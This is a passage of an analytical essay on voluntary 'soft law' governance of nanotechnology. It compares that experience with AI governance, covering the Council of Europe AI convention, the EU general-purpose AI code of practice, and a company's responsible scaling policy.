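Marchant and colleagues wanted a federal agency to back the mark because Americans trusted government agencies more than industry. They cited TRUSTe, a privacy mark for websites, as a warning. Companies certified their own compliance, and the mark soon appeared on the sites of notorious privacy violators. One survey purported to show that sites with the mark were 50 per cent more likely to violate privacy norms than sites without it.

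The proposal is uncomfortably similar to TRUSTe, because firms would do their own testing and certification. Public disclosure and penalties for fraud would help only if someone had the time and expertise to check the results.

I'd expect selection to be an even bigger problem.

Companies with worrying or ambiguous results could decline to apply, and Marchant and colleagues expected most early certifications to go to uncontroversial products. They saw this as an advantage because it would protect the mark's reputation, but it would also mean that regulators learned most about the products that worried them least. A firm that had avoided EPA's programme to keep the word nanotechnology away from its products would also be unlikely to want "NT" printed on its packaging. The authors' 2012 review still listed the mark only as a suggestion, and no US agency has adopted it since.

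### The review of eleven programmes

For that review, Abbott and colleagues used public documents and conference presentations to describe eleven programmes, and placed each on the governance triangle. They then assessed the programmes against the five tasks, and considered how broad their rules were and how much change they required.

| Programme | Who ran it | What it offered | State in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
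| Foresight Guidelines | Foresight Institute, a US think tank | Principles against self-replicating nanomachines | Last updated in 2006 |
| NIOSH guidance | US institute for workplace safety research | Safety advice and recommended exposure limits | Active |
| ISO TC 229 | International standards body | Definitions, test methods and safety guidance | Active |
| Nano Risk Framework | DuPont and Environmental Defense | Six-step risk assessment | Basis of an ISO document |
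| OECD working party | Member governments | Shared testing and information | Active |
| CENARIOS | Innovation Society and TÜV SÜD | Certified risk management | No public developments since 2008 |
| Stewardship programme | EPA | Voluntary reporting of data | Closed in 2009 |
| EU research code | European Commission | Seven principles | Little known |
| Responsible NanoCode | Four British partners | Seven principles, "comply or explain" | Short of money |
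| GoodNanoGuide | International Council on Nanotechnology and partners | Online advice on safe handling | Still a trial version |
| NanoSafety Consortium for Carbon | Carbon nanomaterial companies | Joint testing proposal | In talks with EPA |

All eleven had done some agenda setting, and several had issued norms, though these were often vague. Few actively helped firms put those norms into practice. None did significant monitoring or gave firms strong incentives to comply.

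This finding is about how the programmes were designed. Abbott and colleagues did not measure whether workers' exposure fell or firms changed their practices, and they accept that soft law can have less visible effects. For instance, a company may look for good practice to reduce its insurance costs, and experts who help write an ISO standard spread it among their colleagues. NIOSH has no regulatory power, but its guidance gave employers practical advice when no binding rules existed. But without monitoring, nobody could say how much difference most of the programmes made. In *International harmonization of nanotechnology governance through "soft law" approaches* (2013), Marchant and Abbott described the effects of the international programmes as "inconsistent and limited to date", though they considered the experience a useful precedent.

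### Could voluntary rules win public confidence?

In 2006 Abbott and colleagues doubted that the public would trust purely voluntary controls. By 2012 Abbott and Marchant were arguing that, because of the technology's speed and complexity, agencies would always need soft law alongside traditional regulation and should work to strengthen it.

The two positions are compatible, because the 2006 claim was about voluntary controls on their own. The authors' later evidence also supports that claim. In 2010 they reported that low participation had led many activists to distrust voluntary schemes, and might have strengthened calls for formal regulation or a moratorium. The 2012 review cites opinion research suggesting that industry's own standards may fail to win public trust.

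Yet nanotechnology never met opposition on the scale that GM foods did, even though its voluntary programmes were weak. This suggests that public confidence was a less urgent reason for official oversight than the 2006 article assumed. It doesn't show that the programmes reassured anyone, since most people had probably never heard of them.

Soft law also raises a question of legitimacy, whether or not the public is worried. In a 2025 thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Surber argues that codes, standards bodies and public engagement turn science and industry into political institutions. Experts on a standards committee may influence how much protection workers receive, but voters did not choose them and can't remove them.

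### Binding rules after 2012

Soft law can complement regulation only where regulation exists. In the 2010 handbook, Falkner urged the European Union and the United States to strengthen mandatory reporting. France introduced a compulsory register in 2013, covering companies that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year. Hundreds of companies filed declarations in the first year, compared with 31 American and 13 British volunteers. These figures are not directly comparable because the French law also covers distributors, but the gap is so large that compulsion probably explains much of it.

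The European Union mostly worked through its existing product laws. Its labelling and notification rules for nanomaterials in cosmetics took effect in 2013, and labelling rules for food followed in December 2014. Since 2020, companies that register a chemical under REACH, the main EU chemicals law, have had to describe its nanoscale forms and provide safety information on them. Registration is still required only from one tonne a year, the kind of mass threshold that Marchant had criticized. In 2024 the Commission banned a dozen nanomaterials from cosmetics, including forms of gold and silver, after its scientific advisers raised safety concerns.

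In January 2017 EPA issued a rule requiring companies to report once on the nanoscale materials they make or process, including production volumes, uses and existing data on exposure and hazards. EPA had asked companies to volunteer much the same information nine years earlier. The rule exempts small companies and requires no new tests. Congress had amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, so that EPA must assess the risk of each new chemical before it goes on sale and can order tests more easily. The United States still relies on soft law in workplaces. NIOSH recommended exposure limits for carbon nanotubes in 2013 and silver nanomaterials in 2021, but neither is binding.

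Bosso (2016) observed in *Settling into the midstream* that nanomaterials were coming to market within a mature framework of old statutes and agency routines, and the later rules fit that description. Feitshans, in *Emerging nanoregulations*, calls it a myth that nanotechnology is too new for law to cover and points to a large body of recent legislation.

Among the eleven voluntary programmes, those doing technical work inside established institutions have lasted best. TC 229 has published more than 100 standards, and the OECD working party has continued to adapt test methods. NIOSH also kept producing guidance, although the US government laid off most of its staff in 2025 and later reversed many of the cuts. The Commission appears never to have revised its research code, and the Responsible NanoCode, CENARIOS and the GoodNanoGuide show little public sign of recent activity.

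The OECD's test methods have had an effect that the codes did not. Under a binding decision from 1981, member countries must accept one another's safety data if the laboratories followed OECD test guidelines and good laboratory practice. In 2018 the OECD revised its guidelines for inhalation studies to cover nanomaterials, so a company can run one study and submit it to regulators in many countries. The European Union and the United States still have different rules on labelling and reporting, but they have achieved some of the coordination without harmonization hoped for in the 2010 chapter, though with the help of a binding agreement on data.

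## What can this work teach about governing AI?

The papers are about nanotechnology rather than AI, but two of their three authors later widened the argument. In 2011 Abbott extended the treaty proposal to emerging technologies in general, and Marchant went on to write about soft law for AI.

Most of the explicit links between nanotechnology governance and AI governance come from Marchant and other scholars at Arizona State. Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas (2020), in *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance*, drew lessons for AI from four older fields, including nanotechnology. Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology*, treated nanotechnology and AI as parallel cases and cited the 2009 history article. Few AI writers outside this group seem to cite the nanotechnology papers.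 The comparisons below with a current treaty, a European code and a company's safety policy are new and do not come from Abbott, Marchant or Sylvester.

### A treaty for technologies in general

In *An International Framework Agreement on Scientific and Technological Innovation and Regulation*, Abbott (2011) proposed a single framework convention for risky innovations. It would cover nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics, information technology, cognitive science and future inventions. Abbott did not mention AI by name.

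Abbott thought direct international regulation unrealistic because the world has no legislature, no equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, and few important courts. He wanted a treaty that would coordinate national rules instead. Governments would promise to share information from the earliest stage of a technology and to warn one another before adopting rules that affected trade. "Perhaps most controversially", they would also apply some form of precaution. Later protocols could deal with one technology, or with an issue common to several, such as how to give the public a say in ethical disputes.

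Abbott gave voluntary codes a larger role than the 2006 proposal did. The treaty's institutions would endorse codes that met agreed standards and might draft model codes, so that firms would compete to look responsible. Regulators from different countries would also work together directly. Abbott's example is the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and banking regulators whose guidelines on bank capital many countries adopted without a treaty. Abbott concedes that the 2008 financial crisis showed these guidelines were deficient.

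Abbott preferred the OECD as a host to UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, even though China was not an OECD member. China's absence would be a serious gap for AI, since Chinese companies are among the leading developers. The OECD adopted principles for AI in 2019, but they are not binding.

A general treaty would have had one real advantage, because its institutions would already have existed when AI became a political issue. But governments showed little interest in a treaty on nanotechnology, which was at least a specific subject, and they had even less reason to negotiate about technologies that did not exist yet.

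### Marchant's case for soft law

Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calls soft law a "second-best" approach that is often the only one available at first. Marchant gives largely the same reasons as for nanotechnology, but adds that many of AI's risks, such as biased algorithms and unemployment, are outside any existing agency's jurisdiction.

The 2009 history article had described this last problem. When the FDA considered allowing meat and milk from cloned animals, thousands of people sent comments raising social and ethical objections. The agency replied that it had no mandate to address moral questions. Marchant and colleagues concluded that governments need some way to consider such concerns, but were wary of making regulators judge morality. This lesson arguably suits AI better than nanotechnology, where the main worry was toxicity.

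Because soft law is weakly enforced, Marchant suggests that someone other than a regulator enforce it. Insurers could demand a risk management programme before they cover a company, as some did with nanotechnology. Research funders could attach conditions to grants. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that publicly adopts a code and then breaks it. Courts could treat a private standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant notes that top journals already publish stem cell research only if the scientists show that they followed agreed standards.

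These are better incentives than most of the nanotechnology programmes offered. But an insurer or a court needs a commitment specific enough to tell whether a company has broken it, and Marchant accepts that most AI codes are too general for that.

Marchant also wrote that it was "safe to say" there would be no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time, unless a disaster provoked it. No disaster had occurred when the European Commission proposed a broad AI law a little over two years later, in April 2021. The EU adopted the law in 2024. The forecast has been more accurate for the United States. In a more recent article in the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science and Technology, Marchant writes that the federal government is not regulating AI, and proposes that states use private standards as liability shields.

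### A survey of 634 programmes

In 2021 Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a policy researcher at Arizona State, released a database of AI soft law, which they describe in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. They ran a scoping review, a broad search meant to map a field, and found 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019 that met their definition of soft law and dealt with the governance of AI methods or applications. They labelled each one with up to 107 variables and themes.

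About 90 per cent of the programmes dated from 2017 to 2019, and governments alone had created 36 per cent. According to *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the same survey, 54 per cent were recommendations or strategies and 25 per cent were statements of principle. Only 16 of the 634 were certification schemes or similar voluntary programmes. The most common subject was education and the displacement of workers.

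About 30 per cent of the programmes in Gutierrez and Marchant's sample publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcement or implementation. This measure is generous, because staff training or an internal committee counted as a mechanism, and they did not test whether the mechanisms worked. But the figure may also make soft law look worse than it is, because more than half of the sample were recommendations and strategies, and a national AI strategy often contains nothing to enforce. Counting only codes and standards that set out what companies should do would be more informative.

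The survey's result still resembles that of the 2012 nanotechnology review, which found that none of the eleven programmes did significant monitoring. But the survey stops in 2019, before the EU's AI law and companies' first published policies on catastrophic risks.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention is the closest thing to a test of the 2006 proposal for a nanotechnology treaty, but Abbott and colleagues wanted governments to learn about physical risks before they wrote rules, while the Council of Europe already had firm views about what it wanted to protect, which was human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

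The AI convention therefore contains more duties from the start. Members must protect privacy and equality in the use of AI, provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and assess risks throughout a system's life. These duties apply fully to public authorities. For private companies, each government chooses whether to apply the convention's principles or take other measures. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the EU declared that it would apply the principles to companies through its AI law, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

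The convention has a conference of the parties, and members must report to it on what they have done. But it has no scientific committee like the one Abbott and colleagues wanted, and its duties to share information are loose. It also excludes national defence and most research on systems that developers have not yet released. A company that discovered a dangerous ability in an unreleased model would mostly fall outside the convention, whereas the 2006 design was meant to cover early research.

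The convention also leaves less room for later rules than the 2006 design did. The conference can consider additions and amendments, but the convention sets out no special procedure for protocols, and an amendment takes effect only when every member has accepted it. Under the 2006 design, willing governments could have gone ahead with a protocol while others stayed out.

Ratification has been slow. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe announced, so it was not yet in force. Abbott and colleagues had hoped that an undemanding first step would be quick, but even a treaty that leaves governments this much choice about private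 companies took about twenty months to get its first ratification. Signing has been fairly easy, but it does not by itself oblige a government to carry the treaty out.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is soft law backed by a statute. The AI Act of 2024 requires companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document them and respect copyright. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties only briefly, and the code gives the details. Independent experts wrote it with input from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A company may sign the code and use it to show that it complies with the Act, or show this another way.

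OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

This is much better participation than EPA got for its voluntary nanomaterials programme. A firm lost nothing by ignoring EPA's request, but a company that declines to sign the European code must still obey the Act, and the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it does not. Signing gives a company a recognized way to comply, the kind of benefit that Marchant and colleagues thought a voluntary scheme needed. Having only a few dozen companies to persuade also helped the Commission, so the law may not fully explain the better participation. The Commission's power to enforce these duties began only in August 2026, and it is too early to say whether signatories follow the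 code.

### One company's safety policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy links safeguards to what a model can do. If a model might give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, for instance, the company commits to stronger protection against theft and misuse. Abbott and Snidal's five regulatory tasks show the strengths and weaknesses of such a policy.

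The policy did well at setting the agenda. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents within nine months, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own.

There was little negotiation over standards, because Anthropic writes the standard and can change it. In February 2026 the company dropped an earlier pledge to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. It argued that pausing alone would achieve little if its competitors carried on. A regulated firm could not have removed a legal duty this way.

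Soft law has been implemented better for AI than it was for nanotechnology. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Few of the nanotechnology programmes demonstrably changed a decision.

Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models provide a recent example of monitoring. In November 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the August report and concluded that it understated how much AI was accelerating the company's progress. The same month, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

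None of the eleven nanotechnology programmes had an outside reviewer who publicly contradicted a company in this way. But METR depends on the company's cooperation. For a separate assessment that month, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could accelerate other developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

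Enforcement is the weakest part. METR can criticize Anthropic but cannot penalize it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 adds some enforcement by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for such companies, and because they still write their own frameworks, the law gives them a reason to promise less.

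### How far the analogy holds

In both fields, developers moved ahead while the risks were uncertain and experts disagreed about definitions. The EU presumes that an AI model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold resembles the mass thresholds in chemicals law that Marchant criticized. Developers keep getting more from the same amount of computing, so a model below the threshold may soon be as capable as an earlier one above it.

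But AI differs from nanotechnology in ways that matter for soft law. Most obviously, a small number of companies develop the most advanced models. Regulators therefore know whom to approach, whereas EPA did not with nanomaterials. However, those companies also have more influence over the rules, and if one refuses to take part, it leaves a larger gap in coverage. Knowing who the developers are helps less when one releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone with suitable computers can then run and modify the model.

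The fast pace of AI development strengthens the case for soft law over statutes, because a company or standards body can revise a document in weeks. But the pace also makes soft law less likely to work well. The same organization can weaken the document just as quickly, and monitoring is harder. METR's review, for example, appeared about three months after the report it examined, a long time in AI development.

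National rivalry mostly hurts international efforts to govern AI. Abbott compared competition between innovating countries to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government is tempted to regulate too little even though all would do better with restraint. Marchant likewise thought intense international competition made governments reluctant to hold back AI. Companies face the same pressure, as Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge illustrates. Rejeski noticed such rivalry over nanotechnology, but governments attach far more military and economic importance to AI. Rivalry is probably an even greater obstacle to a binding treaty than to soft law, so it may weaken soft law but still leave it as the main form of cooperation.

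AI regulators also have less existing law to fall back on. When voluntary nanotechnology programmes disappointed, regulators could extend statutes on chemicals, food and cosmetics. If Marchant is right that many AI risks fall outside every agency's jurisdiction, a failed voluntary scheme for AI leaves a larger gap in regulation, and regulators' threats to replace it with binding rules are less believable until a legislature acts.

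### Do voluntary commitments delay binding rules?

Some critics think companies support soft law to avoid binding law. The legal scholar Angela Daly told Tech Monitor that industry sometimes uses ethics to fend off regulation. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, wrote in 2019 that industry was cultivating ethical debates to prevent or delay effective laws. Metzinger also complained that the group had removed firm prohibitions from its guidelines.

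Supporters of soft law accept part of this. *Soft law 2.0* warns that programmes without incentives may be used for "ethic-washing", and says industry's use of soft law is in crisis. They reply that voluntary rules can also prepare the way for binding ones. Marchant argues that soft law provides experience from which regulators can learn, and that it sometimes gradually "hardens" into regulation, citing a 2008 nanotechnology paper written with Sylvester and Abbott. Marchant's own AI example is weak, because the measure California's legislature had passed was only a non-binding resolution supporting a set of AI principles. Gutierrez, in Carnegie Council's *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), adds that governments use soft law partly to signal that hard law is coming.

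Later events offer better examples. The guidelines that Metzinger criticized came out in April 2019. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, and the Act's preamble refers to the guidelines. The Act also bans some uses of AI outright, including certain kinds of social scoring. Similarly, companies first wrote safety policies voluntarily, and the European code and the California law now require much the same documents. It's hard to argue that soft law prevented regulation in these cases, though legislators might have acted sooner without it.

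The American record gives the critics more support. Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and no general federal law has followed. Nobody can say whether Congress would have acted if the companies had promised nothing. For nanomaterials, EPA's compulsory reporting rule came about seven years after its voluntary programme ended. A government can reduce the risk of such delays by fixing the date of the binding rules before it asks for voluntary cooperation. The EU did this for general-purpose AI, and companies' legal duties began less than a month after the voluntary code was published.
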